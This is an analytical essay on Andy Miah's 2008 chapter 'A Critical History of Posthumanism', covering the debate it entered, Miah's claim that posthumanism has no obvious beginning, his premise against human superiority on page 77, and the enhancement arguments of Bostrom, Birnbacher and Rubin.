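# Andy Miah's "A Critical History of Posthumanism" (2008)

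## What is the chapter, and what debate did it enter?

*A Critical History of Posthumanism* (2008) is a book chapter in which the bioethicist Andy Miah traces the history of posthumanism, which questions whether human beings have a fixed nature and a special place above other beings. Miah argues that this history has no obvious beginning in philosophy. The chapter appeared in *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity*, a collection edited by the ethicists Bert Gordijn and Ruth Chadwick. It is chapter 5, starting on page 71, and the first of four chapters in the part titled "Posthumanity". The book came out in late 2008, although Apress's sales listing gives a copyright date of 2009.

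Miah completed a doctorate on bioethics and genetic enhancement in 2002 and published *Genetically Modified Athletes*, a book on gene technology in sport, in 2004. He has held the chair in science communication at the University of Salford since 2014, according to FutureEverything's *Profile*. By his own account, he belonged to the early scholarly community of transhumanists, people who hope to surpass human limits through technology, so he wrote the chapter as an insider, though a critical one. In his 2003 article *Be Very Afraid*, he argued that transhumanism failed to persuade because nobody had made clear how it could take hold in a cautious society. He proposed sport, which already prizes physical transcendence, as the place where it might become normal.

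### The terms

Human enhancement means using medicine or technology to improve healthy people rather than treat illness. Gordijn and Chadwick contrast medicine's long-standing aim of *restitutio ad integrum*, making a patient whole again, with enhancement's aim of *transformatio ad optimum*, improving someone who is already well. Ritalin is therapy for a child with an attention disorder, but an attempt at enhancement for a healthy student who takes it before an exam. The line between the two is disputed. In another 2008 article, *Engineering Greater Resilience or Radical Transhuman Enhancement*, Miah sorted the earlier arguments into two groups. Some writers ask whether accepting certain therapies would gradually lead to enhancement. Others ask whether the distinction deserves so much attention, often in reply to the claim that therapy, carried to its logical end, already includes much of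 what people now call enhancement.

Humanism here means the view, as its posthumanist critics describe it, that humans share a fixed nature and hold a special status above other beings. Anthropocentrism means treating humans as the centre or highest point of the natural or moral order. Jansen, Leeuwenkamp and Urricelqui Ramos (2021), in *Posthumanism and the ‘posterizing impulse’*, identify Giovanni Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486), in which God leaves human beings free to become brutes or angels, as an important source of the humanist view. Pico does not fit the claim about a fixed nature, since he thinks humans are special because their nature is open. But he does rank them above the animals, and posthumanists object to that ranking most of all. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, grants humanism its cultural, moral and scientific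 achievements but faults it for needlessly defining humans as radically different from animals and technological objects. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, adds that Western societies ranked humans in the same way, placing women, enslaved people and disabled people, among others, at the margins of what counted as human.

Posthumanism questions both humanism and anthropocentrism. Like transhumanism, it regards the human as changeable. Transhumanists, however, hold that people should be free to use technology to surpass present human limits, perhaps even becoming something other than human. The biologist Julian Huxley named the idea in 1957, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to promote it. Transhumanists want to end ageing and greatly extend human mental and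 physical capacities. Because they keep the Enlightenment's confidence in reason and progress, the literary theorist Cary Wolfe, quoted by Jansen and colleagues, regards transhumanism as "an intensification of humanism".

Critical posthumanism, which has roots in literary and cultural theory, is the strand most wary of transhumanism. Stefan Herbrechter, one of its main exponents, calls it "the ongoing deconstruction of humanism" in *Returning to Critical Posthumanism*. He means that people continually take humanist assumptions apart without expecting to leave them behind soon. He also insists on distinguishing posthumanism, a discourse, from the posthuman, a figure.

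That separation matters because "posthuman" belongs to both vocabularies. It can mean a future being who has outgrown the human species, or it can express a criticism of an old idea about beings who already exist. Miah used the word in two different ways within three months. An April 2005 entry on Miah's blog (2005–2006) discusses Matt Nagle, a paralysed man who had controlled an artificial limb through a brain implant. Miah was excited by the technology but declined to call it posthuman because it was still therapy. In June, after a public debate about memory, Miah wrote that "becoming posthuman need not imply radical, futuristic technologies" and pointed to photo-sharing websites as a sign that ordinary digital life was already changing what it means to be human.

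### The debate before 2008

Tabbi (2024) notes in *Mary Shelley’s Modern and Shelley Jackson’s Postmodern Prometheus* that most scholars credit the literary critic Ihab Hassan with coining "posthumanism". He used it in "Prometheus as Performer: Toward a Posthumanist Culture?", which he first gave as a talk at a symposium on postmodern performance and then published in the Winter 1977 issue of The Georgia Review. The Oxford English Dictionary traces the older, hyphenated adjective "post-human" to a 1916 discussion of eugenics.

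The founding document is an odd one, because Hassan wrote it as a masque, a play for several voices, with characters including Text, Mythotext and Metatext. As Jansen and colleagues describe it, Text announces that five hundred years of humanism may be ending and that Vitruvian Man, Leonardo's drawing of a man inside a circle and a square, has broken out of his frame. Mythotext answers that nothing sudden has happened, since science and imagination first came together by firelight in the caves of Lascaux, and that Prometheus, who stole fire for humanity, was a trickster and a thief. Hassan does not settle the quarrel, and he calls the new word itself a "dubious neologism". On a reading that Jansen and colleagues take from the philosophers Robert Ranisch and Stefan Sorgner, the masque foretells the end of an image that people have had of themselves, not the extinction of the species, and human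 biology may stay exactly as it was. Text and Mythotext already disagree about when the change began, and Miah's claim that posthumanism has no obvious beginning puts him nearer to Mythotext.

In 1985 the feminist theorist Donna Haraway published "A Manifesto for Cyborgs". A cyborg is a hybrid of machine and organism, and Haraway used it both as a fiction and as a description of how people already live with technology. The cyborg blurs several boundaries, which Ferrando lists as those between humans and other animals, between organisms and machines, and between the physical and the nonphysical. Herbrechter regards it as the nearest thing critical posthumanism has to an emblem. In a review of Wolfe's *What Is Posthumanism?*, the critic Neil Badmington corrects Haraway's own recollection by pointing out that the essay never uses the word "posthuman". Haraway did use the word for a time afterwards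 but gave it up, complaining in a 2006 interview that enthusiasts for technological enhancement could appropriate it too easily. In *When Species Meet*, published in the same year as Miah's chapter, Haraway wrote: "I am not a posthumanist". Whether the 1985 essay belongs in a history of posthumanism therefore depends on whether the historian follows the word or the ideas.

In *How We Became Posthuman*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (1999) turned to the body, which talk of merging with machines had tended to leave out. She asked how people came to think of information as separate from any material that carries it. Murphy, in *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, describes how the book follows this idea from the Macy Conferences to the age of computers and virtual reality. Cybernetics, the science of control and communication, took shape at these mid-century meetings.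 The prologue begins with the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A person with two computer terminals must decide, from the replies on the screen, which of two unseen correspondents is a man and which is a woman. In the better-known version, one of the two is a machine. In both versions, intelligence becomes a matter of handling symbols correctly, and Hayles calls the result an "erasure of embodiment".

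According to Hayles, this history produced a "posthuman view" in which the body is merely the first prosthesis a person learns to operate, and there is no essential difference between bodily existence and computer simulation. The view alarmed her, and she wrote that her book started from "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare". But in a line quoted in Techgnosis' *Mind and Philosophy*, she says that "Posthumanity is already here", and the open question is what kind of posthumans people will be.

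The political scientist Francis Fukuyama brought the word "posthuman" to a wider public with *Our Posthuman Future: Consequences of the Biotechnology Revolution* (2002), which treats the posthuman as something still to come. Fukuyama worried that biotechnology could alter human nature, on which he thought human rights and liberal democracy depend, and he wanted states to regulate it. Badmington finds the book's tone "hysterical", and asks why two of the most prominent books on posthumanism, this one and Hayles's, should both express anxiety about the waning of humanism. Hayles had a different fear, however, which was that people would forget they have bodies. In an endorsement reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Andy Miah*, Fukuyama praised Miah's *Genetically Modified Athletes* as a comprehensive analysis of how athletes would use genetic technology and why existing doping rules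 were inadequate.

By the middle of the decade, literary theorists and bioethicists were using the same word for different concerns. Miah raised the problem in August 2005 in Barcelona, at a joint meeting of two European societies for medical ethics and the philosophy of medicine, where Chadwick gave a keynote on the meaning of enhancement. In his paper, Miah asked how much weight futuristic scenarios should carry in present debates about health care. He also argued that posthumanism and transhumanism draw on different literatures and have different aims. In a blog entry on the meeting, he reported considerable scepticism among doctors, many of whom did not see transforming the species as part of their job.

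### The editors' plan

The editors, Gordijn and Chadwick, treat medical enhancement and posthumanity "along the same general lines". Each part starts with history and concepts, then presents the ethical cases for and against, by writers the editors chose because they were well known for their views. Urban Wiesing, a historian of medicine, opens the part on enhancement with a history that begins in antiquity. Miah's chapter opens the part on posthumanity, ahead of chapters by Dieter Birnbacher, Bostrom and Charles Rubin. Miah's task was therefore historical, and the editors left it mainly to other contributors to judge whether becoming posthuman would be good or bad.

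The editors also tell a short history of their own, which does have a beginning. They trace the idea of improving people by medical means from Francis Bacon and René Descartes in the seventeenth century to the Marquis de Condorcet at the end of the eighteenth. The hope of improving the body then belonged to a wider scientific optimism that also promised mastery over nature and a perfect society. Nuclear weapons and environmental damage discredited the promise of mastery over nature, while Stalinism, Maoism and Nazism discredited that of a perfect society. Enthusiasm for improving the body survived, and the editors suggest that disappointment elsewhere may even have strengthened it. Seventeenth-century doctors could do little more than ease symptoms, but cosmetic surgeons and makers of mood-altering drugs now sell improvements to paying customers. The editors' history follows a practical ambition,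 which is easier to date than a change in how people understand themselves.

The word "posthuman" has its futuristic meaning throughout the introduction. Enhancement, the editors write, might one day change people so radically that "human being" would no longer be the right name for the result. They describe three routes to such a being:

- **Machine implants.** People make more and more use of bioelectronic devices and neural engineering to improve movement, the senses and thought, until the biological and technical systems fuse. The editors cite the physicist Michio Kaku and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.
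- **Inherited genetic changes.** Somatic gene therapy alters only the patient's own body cells, but changes to the germ line pass to the patient's children. If people made such changes consistently over many generations, a new species might emerge, as the biologist Lee Silver had suggested in 1997.
- **Uploading.** A scanner records the structure of connections in a brain in fine detail, and a computer then runs that structure as software. The resulting mind could have a virtual body or inhabit a robot. The source here is the World Transhumanist Association.

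Mind uploading depends most heavily on the assumption that a mind is a pattern of information and can exist without its original body. Hayles had attacked that assumption, but the introduction does not discuss her objection.

The editors concede that all three scenarios were "still firmly in the realm of science fiction". They nonetheless thought it wrong to put off the debate, since space travel, test-tube babies, radio, television, mobile phones and the World Wide Web had also been science fiction a hundred years earlier. This is not their best argument, because radio already existed in 1908 and the list leaves out inventions that never arrived. The editors also remark that people have a poor record of predicting technology, which is as good a reason to doubt the three scenarios as to prepare for them. The steroids, cosmetic operations and non-medical prescriptions of their own day give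 them a better argument. Doctors were already altering healthy people on request, so the ethical questions about that could be debated before anyone became posthuman.

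## How does Miah define posthumanism and tell its history?

Miah writes that posthumanism "has no obvious beginning, middle or end point in philosophical thought". This account is based on the passage containing that claim, which he posted on his own website, and on a few more sentences from the chapter that later authors quote.

Miah's claim is only about posthumanist ideas. The word "posthumanism" has a beginning, in Hassan's masque, and so does each of the technologies that posthumanists discuss. Miah does not think the ideas came from nowhere, since he says that the history of philosophy is "scattered with" moments at which people appealed to them. These moments need not be connected, and the thinkers concerned may never have heard of one another, whereas a historian of utilitarianism can go from Bentham to Mill to Sidgwick, knowing that Mill had read Bentham and Sidgwick had read Mill.

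*On Progress and Reason*, an article on transhumanism and its posthumanist critics, gives a much shorter history. It follows Wolfe in dating the word's arrival in current critical debate to the mid-1990s and in tracing the main line of thought to the 1960s, when the philosopher Michel Foucault called man "an invention of recent date" that was perhaps nearing its end. Foucault meant a concept that had appeared in European thought at a certain time and could disappear while human beings lived on. Wolfe traces Foucault's influence on critics who read him and continued his argument. Miah seems to look for earlier ideas that resemble posthumanism, and a historian can never be sure of having found the first of those.

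### The comparison with postmodernism

Miah thought that theoretical work on posthumanism had reached about the stage where postmodernism stood in the early 1990s. He also thought that posthumanism could cause similar divisions within and between disciplines.

Postmodernism by then had a large literature but no agreed meaning. For architects it was a style that brought back ornament and historical quotation after decades of plain glass and concrete. The philosopher Jean-François Lyotard had defined it in 1979 as disbelief in grand stories such as that of human progress, while the critic Fredric Jameson in 1991 described it as the culture of late capitalism. People who argued over whether postmodernism was a good thing often meant different things by it. "Posthuman" had a similar problem in 2008, when Miah's own editors and the literary theorists used it in different senses. Miah's readers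 could also take the comparison as a warning that the word might not last, because Linda Hutcheon, a leading theorist of postmodernism, had declared postmodernism over in 2002.

Posthumanism also developed from postmodernism, as well as resembling it. Ferrando (2019), in *What Is Philosophical Posthumanism?*, the opening part of a book, describes posthumanism as arising within and after postmodernism. Feminist, black, gay and lesbian, postcolonial and disabled writers had shown that the supposedly neutral human subject was a partial one, and posthumanists built on their work. Hassan had made the link himself in *The Postmodern Turn*, ten years after the masque, where he wrote that postmodernism "still reaches for something larger, something other, which some call posthumanism".

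Posthumanists also inherited the question of what "post-" means. Herbrechter remarks on the prefix's "curious temporal logic" and refers readers to Lyotard, who denied that the postmodern simply comes after the modern. Lyotard thought a work could be postmodern while modern art was still emerging, because "post" describes a way of going back over something and questioning it, which people can do at any time. If Miah's "post" is of this kind, a posthumanism with no beginning is less paradoxical than it sounds.

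### Old philosophy and new technology

Miah defines posthumanism as both "a particular reading of the history of philosophy" and an effort to rework accepted ideas of the human in light of emerging technologies.

The passage names no philosophers, but Julien Offray de La Mettrie's *Machine Man* (1748), which describes the human being as a biological machine, can be read this way. *On Progress and Reason* understandably places the book among the ancestors of transhumanism, since if every feature of a person follows from the working of the parts, an engineer who understands the parts might improve them. A posthumanist can instead read the book as removing the main reason for putting humans in a class of their own. Descartes had already called animals machines but exempted humans on the ground that they have souls, and La Mettrie rejected that exemption.

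Ferrando lists technologies that prompt the reworking, from pacemakers and advanced prostheses to the radio-frequency chips that some people have put under their skin. These make it harder to say where a person's body stops, though they don't prove any philosophical thesis. Someone who has found that question hard in the case of a chip may reread Descartes with more suspicion. *On Progress and Reason* cites Miah's chapter, along with books by Herbrechter and Ferrando, on how the joint evolution of people and technology is undermining any stable idea of human nature.

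Miah also says that posthumanism, understood as a set of philosophical concerns about biology, is driven to pursue novelty, and that this explains why it is "inherently future oriented". But biology is not in itself forward-looking, and its most unsettling lesson about people's place in nature, that they descend from other animals, concerns the past. The claim makes sense if it is about biotechnology, which keeps supplying new cases. It is then also consistent with Miah's discussion of old philosophy, because these future cases disturb assumptions inherited from the past.

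Herbrechter's *Critical Posthumanism, Now* (2025) describes a "popular" or "ambient" posthumanism that circulates through news, images and speculative technology. It tends to be either dystopian or euphoric, and it often deliberately mixes science fact with science fiction. This is a risk for philosophers who rely on the latest biotechnology for examples, because they will first encounter many of them in this form.

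In the passage he posted, Miah names biology and otherwise refers only to "emerging technologies", without mentioning artificial intelligence. This emphasis on biology suits a volume on medical ethics and sets Miah apart from Hayles, who traces posthumanism's history through cybernetics and the computer.

Miah is harder to place among the schools of posthumanism. Ferrando distinguishes critical posthumanism, in which Hayles is a central figure, from cultural posthumanism, which is indebted to Haraway, and both from philosophical posthumanism. Miah's passage is closest to the last, since it uses "philosophy" or "philosophical" five times in six sentences. He finds appeals to posthuman "idea(l)s" scattered through the history of philosophy. A posthuman idea might be that humans are neither fixed nor supreme, while a posthuman ideal sounds more like a being worth becoming, which is what transhumanists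 want. By writing "idea(l)s", Miah includes both posthumanism and transhumanism in one history, though he had kept the two movements apart in his Barcelona paper.

*Transcendent Conformity*, a chapter on technology and human agency, attributes to Miah a contrast between the transhumanist belief in progress towards a desired end and posthumanism as the ethical investigation of "perpetual becoming". It cites page 23, but Miah's chapter runs from page 71 to page 94, so the phrase may come from a draft. It fits the published thesis well. If people have always changed along with their tools, neither the human nor the posthuman is a finished state. Pearce, by contrast, has a destination in mind when he says that people will have to engineer paradise for themselves.

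### The "post" on page 77

Miah defines his position most clearly on page 77 of the book. In a passage that Ferrando quotes, he writes that a crucial premise of posthumanism is a "critical stance towards the idea that humans are a superior species", so the "post" "need not imply moving beyond humanness in some biological or evolutionary manner". He says the starting point should be "what has been omitted from an anthropocentric worldview".

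"Posthumanism" can be read as "posthuman" plus "ism", a doctrine about the beings who come after us, or as "post" plus "humanism", an argument with humanists. *On Progress and Reason* takes the second sense to be the usual one, in which a conception of humankind ends but humankind continues. Miah agrees that the first, biological sense is optional, but he argues against something slightly different, the ranking of species (p. 77).

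A person can attack humanism and still rank humans above other species. *Transcendent Conformity* quotes the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who distinguishes criticism of the Western ideal of "Man" as the measure of all things from criticism of the hierarchy of species. Mary Wollstonecraft, for example, challenged only the ideal. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), she protested that men treated reason as their own property, but she began by asserting that reason raises human beings above the brutes. Her case for women depends on the human superiority that Miah's posthumanist questions.

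A posthumanist can deny that humans are superior to other animals and still accept that they are different, since no other animal writes books or passes laws. The posthumanist objects to concluding from such abilities that humans rank higher, because that requires a reason to rank species by those abilities and not by, say, flight or longevity. Some posthumanist theories go further and put people, animals and objects on one level as parts of a network. The political theorists Erika Cudworth and Steve Hobden, whom *Transcendent Conformity* quotes, complain that such theories cannot deal with power, because an account of who dominates whom has to tell the parties apart. Nothing on page 77 commits Miah to such a theory.

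The phrase "need not" is also weaker than "does not". It allows posthumanists to take an interest in biological change, and even to welcome it, provided they don't make it the definition of posthumanism. In the conference paper *Justifying Human Enhancement*, Miah (2013) later argued for a posthuman future "intimately tied" to enhancement technology. This is consistent with page 77 and shows that Miah never objected to enhancement itself.

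### One implant, two accounts

An invented case shows how much depends on which of these senses we choose. Suppose a woman cannot move her arms, and surgeons place a small array of electrodes in her motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. When she tries to reach for a cup, the electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons. Software trained to match patterns of firing to intended movements then drives a robotic arm. She gets better with practice because her brain and the software adjust to each other.

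Anyone who takes "post" biologically will ask what the implant adds. If the woman only lifts cups with it, it restores an ordinary ability, which is why Miah, writing about Nagle in 2005, called such an implant therapy. If she could control a dozen arms in different cities, she would be doing something no human has done before. The argument is then about how many arms, or how much speed and strength, she would need before "human" was the wrong word. She would fall below that threshold again if surgeons removed the implant.

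On the page 77 approach, the woman's case is interesting for what it reveals about everyone else. Her reach for the cup depends on neurons, code, motors and weeks of training, and she would find it hard to say where her own contribution stops. Reaching with an arm of flesh also depends on circuits in the spinal cord that nobody chooses or can observe in themselves. Neither reach fits the old, flattering picture in which the mind forms an intention and the body merely carries it out. *Transcendent Conformity* quotes the political theorist Jane Bennett, who holds that an actant, meaning anything that makes a difference to events, "never really acts alone". The implant makes this easier to notice, but it is just as true of people without one.

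So far the example counts only against the idea of a self-contained human agent. Someone who believes in human superiority could fairly reply that no other species builds brain implants. To reach Miah's premise, one has to consider what that reply leaves out, including the monkeys used in earlier research. In 2002, John Donoghue's group at Brown University reported that monkeys could steer a cursor through electrodes in the motor cortex. Nagle's trial was able to build on that work because monkey and human brains control movement in much the same way. The monkeys' role does not refute the claim of superiority, since one can admit kinship and still rank humans higher, but it makes the claim look more like a decision about whom to credit than an observation.

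### Who counts as a posthumanist?

If posthumanism is a way of reading old philosophy, a determined reader could find it almost anywhere. Calvin thought human nature corrupt and Hobbes thought it quarrelsome, but a history that grouped them with Haraway for that reason would be useless. E-International Relations' *The Spectrum of Critical Humanism(s)* sets out six ways of questioning the human, and argues that criticism by itself "is not a full posthuman move". Ferrando defines posthumanism much more broadly, as a "transhistorical attitude" as well as an academic one, and traces images of hybrid beings back at least to a lion-headed figurine from Germany that is about 32,000 years old. A history that goes back that far certainly has no obvious beginning, but it is hard to say what it would exclude.

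Miah's premise on page 77 does exclude some thinkers. It excludes Calvin, because his fallen humans still have dominion over the animals. More surprisingly, it also excludes Winwood Reade. In *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872), as *On Progress and Reason* recounts, Reade predicted that science would transform the human body and invent immortality, and one scholar sees the book as the blueprint of modern transhumanism. But Reade still wanted humans to rank above the rest of nature. He despised the present body because it belonged to "the lower animals", and he looked forward to "the conquest of creation".

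The premise's greater difficulty is whom it includes. Montaigne fits easily, since in the sixteenth century he mocked people's presumption in setting themselves above the beasts, and wondered whether his cat was playing with him when he thought he was playing with her. But he is also one of the most celebrated humanists of the Renaissance. Foucault, with whom Wolfe's genealogy starts, fits less clearly because his argument concerned "man" as an object of knowledge, not whether humans outrank other species. *On Progress and Reason* points out that Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* made humans look less distinct from other animals, and also made humanity look like a passing stage in an endless evolution. Posthumanists can take up the first idea and transhumanists the second.

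Miah's best reply is to point to his own wording, since he speaks of "moments" in the history of philosophy and of a "reading" of it. Finding a posthumanist moment in Montaigne does not make him part of a movement. Jorge Luis Borges made a similar point about Kafka in a 1951 essay. He had noticed something of Kafka in Zeno's paradoxes and in Kierkegaard, and he observed that nobody would have seen the likeness if Kafka had never written. Zeno and Kierkegaard share a history only because Kafka's readers give them one. On this view, Montaigne can be both a humanist and a precursor of posthumanism.

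The other half of the definition also helps, because Montaigne was not reworking the idea of the human under pressure from emerging technologies. If posthumanism requires both activities, he was doing at most half of it. But a posthumanism that requires new technology does have a beginning, somewhere in the later twentieth century, and only the material it reads has none. Miah's phrase "as much as" leaves unclear whether both halves are necessary. The more defensible version of his thesis is probably that posthumanism is a recent way of reading older material.

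Even so, the filter may need to be stricter. Ferrando reports Wolfe's warning that studying animals is not in itself posthumanist, since an uncritical pluralism can become mere "incorporation". For example, someone might argue that chimpanzees deserve rights because they reason and grieve much as people do. That person questions human superiority, at least over chimpanzees, but still uses humans as the standard for deciding who deserves rights. Miah's instruction to look for what an anthropocentric view has omitted would reveal this problem if one applied it strictly, because the argument still leaves out octopuses and oaks.

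The reply can't easily account for the bracketed letter. Reade fails the test on page 77, yet the history of philosophy that Miah describes in the other passage includes appeals to posthuman ideals, and Reade's immortal conquerors of creation are a very plain example of such ideals. Either the history is broader than the definition, or "ideals" means something more modest than it appears to. *On Progress and Reason* warns that transhumanists can appropriate parts of posthumanist theory for their own ends, and a history that includes their ideals as well as their critics' ideas makes that easier.

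## Does Miah's account give a reason to enhance human beings?

Miah's account removes one objection to enhancing people, but it does not give a reason to do it. The objection is that humans stand above other creatures because of their nature, so anyone who tampers with that nature risks losing something uniquely valuable. If humans are not a superior species, as Miah holds, the objection rests on a false premise. To argue for enhancement, one must also claim that a particular change would make somebody's life better, or that people are entitled to change themselves whether or not it does.

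Other objections to enhancement do not depend on how humans rank among species. Operations can go wrong, and drugs can cost too much for most people. Fukuyama's fear for equal rights is largely about how enhanced and unenhanced people would rank against each other, so comparing humans with other animals does not answer it.

The premise may even count against enhancement, since a programme to produce better humans seems to put humans back at the centre. In a note reposted by the blog Synthetic Zero, the philosopher David Roden calls transhumanism's values "largely humanist". In his view, transhumanists, like humanists, want to cultivate human values, and hope to add technology to the older methods of education and politics.

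Roden's definitions also show why this is a tension rather than a contradiction. For him, humanists are anthropocentric only if they think humans are superior to all or most nonhumans, as well as importantly distinct from them. Someone can therefore want a better memory without thinking that humans are superior to other species.

A posthumanist has to decide whose lives to improve first. In *Better Humans?*, a review of a sceptical book by the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, Miah (2013) associates posthumanists with concern for the well-being of other species and with using technology to help nature flourish. Such a posthumanist would need a reason to spend a research budget on human memory before coral reefs. She could support enhancing other animals too. Miah's 2011 essay for BBVA OpenMind, *Ethics Issues Raised by Human Enhancement*, cites George Dvorsky's argument that the ability to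 enhance humans brings an obligation to "uplift" other animals. But if uplifting a chimpanzee means making it more like a person, this still treats humans as the standard.

### Bostrom's argument from what people already want

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, two chapters after Miah's, Bostrom (2008) argues directly that enhancement could be good. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general central capacity far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. He lists three general central capacities: healthspan, the ability to stay healthy, active and productive; cognition, which includes memory, reasoning and the appreciation of music and humour, among other things; and emotion, the ability to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people. A woman who stayed vigorous for three centuries would therefore be posthuman even if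 her mind were ordinary.

Bostrom defends two claims: that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that it could be very good for most people now alive to become posthuman. He starts from what people already want. In a survey he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older, but 64% thought reaching that age would be worth it even if they had to watch their diet, exercise regularly, and avoid smoking, alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects that people answer the first question as they think they ought to, and he trusts their choices more. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health. He argues that the very old are best placed to judge whether another year is worth having, and that most of them want it. He also thinks gifted musicians are usually keener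 to improve than people with no ear for music, which suggests that improving such a capacity remains valuable near the top of the human range.

The next step is an extrapolation, because a 90-year-old is judging the next year, not the next three hundred. Bostrom admits that new information or better reasoning could overturn the argument. He also argues that the range of possible posthuman lives is vastly larger than the range of human ones, so it would be odd if all the best lives fell within the smaller range. The larger range presumably contains worse lives too, but Bostrom only needs some posthuman lives to be very good.

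His second claim raises a problem of identity. It may be good to be Joseph Haydn, but an ordinary Joe Bloggs would gain nothing by turning into Haydn if he lost everything that made him Bloggs. Bostrom replies that someone could acquire new capacities gradually and keep her memories, projects and friends. A baby changes at least as much in growing up, and nobody considers that a misfortune.

Bostrom's argument does not depend on how humans rank against other species, so a reader who thinks humans rank highest could accept every step. He also sets aside feasibility, cost, risk and the effects on society, so even if he is right, he has shown only that some posthuman lives are worth having, not that anyone should pursue them now. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, Vaccari (2019) rejects even that conclusion, arguing that this kind of defence needs values with some universal standing and cannot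 secure them, which leaves posthumanity with "no normative force". That objection is more convincing against godlike intellects than against a healthy 150-year-old, whose pleasures we can understand.

### Is self-improvement part of human nature?

Birnbacher's chapter comes between Miah's and Bostrom's. Shores (2009) summarises it section by section in *Birnbacher, "Posthumanity, Transhumanism and Human Nature," summary*. Like Miah, Birnbacher doubts that becoming posthuman means crossing a clear biological line, but he reaches this view by analysing concepts.

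Birnbacher tests three ways of defining the human species. A common essence does not help classify hybrids and other borderline cases. Descent from humans is not enough, because humans might eventually have descendants whom we would not call human. Genes do not provide a definition, because no fixed set seems to be common to all humans and nobody can say how much variation is too much. Birnbacher therefore treats "human" as a cluster concept, a loose group of features with no exact definition. A robot with a human brain might count as human, but a human body with a computer for a brain might not.

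He finds human nature just as hard to define. A definition as general as embodiment or vulnerability rules out no enhancement, since posthumans would have bodies and weaknesses too. But if we make the definition specific enough to rule some out, either transhumanists or their opponents will reject it as partisan. Birnbacher adds that people have always tried to improve themselves, so posthumans would at least be continuing a human habit. He concludes that "posthumanism" is "an unduly hyperbolic (and misleading) name" for the next stage of that effort.

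In the next chapter, Bostrom denies that this is a reason for enhancement. He doubts that people have an inborn love of innovation, given how often they have persecuted inventors. Even if they did, he thinks too much of human nature is "thoroughly unrespectable" for being part of it to count in something's favour. He is right, and the point applies equally to Miah's history. Posthuman ideals may be bad even if philosophers have been appealing to them for centuries.

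### Rubin's case against transhumanism

Rubin (2008), in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, thinks transhumanists cannot say what enhancement is for. He draws mainly on their public statements, including Bostrom's list of frequently asked questions and the philosopher Max More's "Principles of Extropy". These promise health, happiness and long life, which almost everyone wants. But Rubin argues that such goods get their meaning from human limits. We value compassion because we have separate bodies and can suffer, and we admire people who try to become better because doing so is hard. If technology removes these limits, we no longer know what the promises mean.

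Transhumanists can answer that posthumans will discover values we cannot yet grasp. Rubin compares this answer to religious faith and thinks it gives nobody a reasoned ground for acting now. Transhumanists can also leave everything to individual choice, but then they give up on saying which choices are good. Rubin sees the result as "a variety of nihilism."

His case is weaker against modest changes. A person can know that another healthy year would be good for her without knowing what a posthuman would value. Rubin replies that the logic of transhumanism keeps leading beyond such modest aims. According to the summary of *Posthuman Life* in The Kurzweil Library's *How Human Will Posthumans Be?*, Roden argues that we cannot anticipate how posthumans would assess the world. Together with his remark about humanist values, this leaves defenders of enhancement with an awkward choice, because their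 programme is more humanist the closer it stays to goods we understand, but they can say less in its favour as it moves away from them.

Rubin also notes that transhumanists reject speciesism, the view that moral status depends strongly on belonging to a particular species. He fears that posthumans may care as little for ordinary humans as humans have cared for other animals. Miah's premise offers some protection, since it challenges the ranking of species and not just our place in it. Posthumans might not accept that premise, but under it they would have no better claim to rule than we do.

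### Miah's own case

Miah defended enhancement in other works. His 2008 article on resilience and radical enhancement divides enhancements into traits of accepted value, traits of contested value and radical transhuman changes. The 2011 essay gives fluoride in tap water, breast enlargement and the ability to fly as examples. Doctors treat illness because it causes suffering, and Miah argues that the same concern can justify some enhancements. A treatment that made healthy people resistant to a disease would be an obvious candidate.

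Relieving health-related suffering is a good reason for enhancement, but it comes from medical ethics and does not extend to giving people the ability to fly. Miah accepts this limit. He writes that an argument for one kind of enhancement may fail for another, and that bioethicists should treat living to 200 quite differently from immortality. He also concedes that the first trials on healthy people would conflict with the doctor's duty to do no harm. In *A Cure for Humanity*, Hauskeller examines how transhumanists equate enhancement with therapy much more broadly, presenting human nature itself as deficient and radical enhancement as the cure. Miah's appeal to health-related suffering is narrower, at least in 2008.

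The article's abstract also lists the need for animal experiments among the practical obstacles. Here the premise on page 77 of the chapter makes enhancement harder to justify. If humans are not superior to mice, it is harder to defend making mice ill so that healthy people can become even healthier.

Miah's doubts about superiority are clearer in his exchange with Bostrom. In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a blissful future being urges present humans to conquer ageing, expand their minds and raise their well-being. Miah (2007) answers in *Letter to Utopia, v1.0*, a draft of the reply published the following April, that "your enhanced status does not make you superior to me". Bostrom could agree, since his chapter assumes that human and posthuman persons have equal moral status. But Miah also doubts that constant bliss would be an improvement. He would gladly give up kidney stones,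 but not the hardship of raising a child, and he thinks his own long relationship has grown through difficulty. He also asks what has happened to the animals in Utopia and whether they are happy. He still expects enhancement to come in small steps, and suggests looking to other species for ideas, such as seeing in the dark.

In his 2013 talk, Miah allows that posthumanism need not be about enhancement at all, but says that enhancement nevertheless seems to him crucial to it. He then gives three grounds for enhancement:

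- **Function.** People use laser surgery to see better or drugs to think more clearly.
- **Creative expression.** They use make-up, or more drastically cosmetic surgery, to explore new ways of looking.
- **Ritual.** They use tattoos, piercing or scarification to mark themselves out or to show that they belong to a group.

In his summary of the talk, Miah calls these justifications, but in the talk itself he introduces them as trends that "explain" why people pursue enhancement. The difference matters because knowing why people get tattoos, for example, does not tell us whether they should.

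### Biocultural capital

Miah brings the three grounds together under the term "biocultural capital". Miah (2007) derives the term partly from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's "cultural capital", the knowledge, tastes and manners that give a person standing, and partly from discussions of posthumanism. On this view, changing one's body is like learning a language or buying a new phone, because each adds to the assets and experiences that distinguish one person from another.

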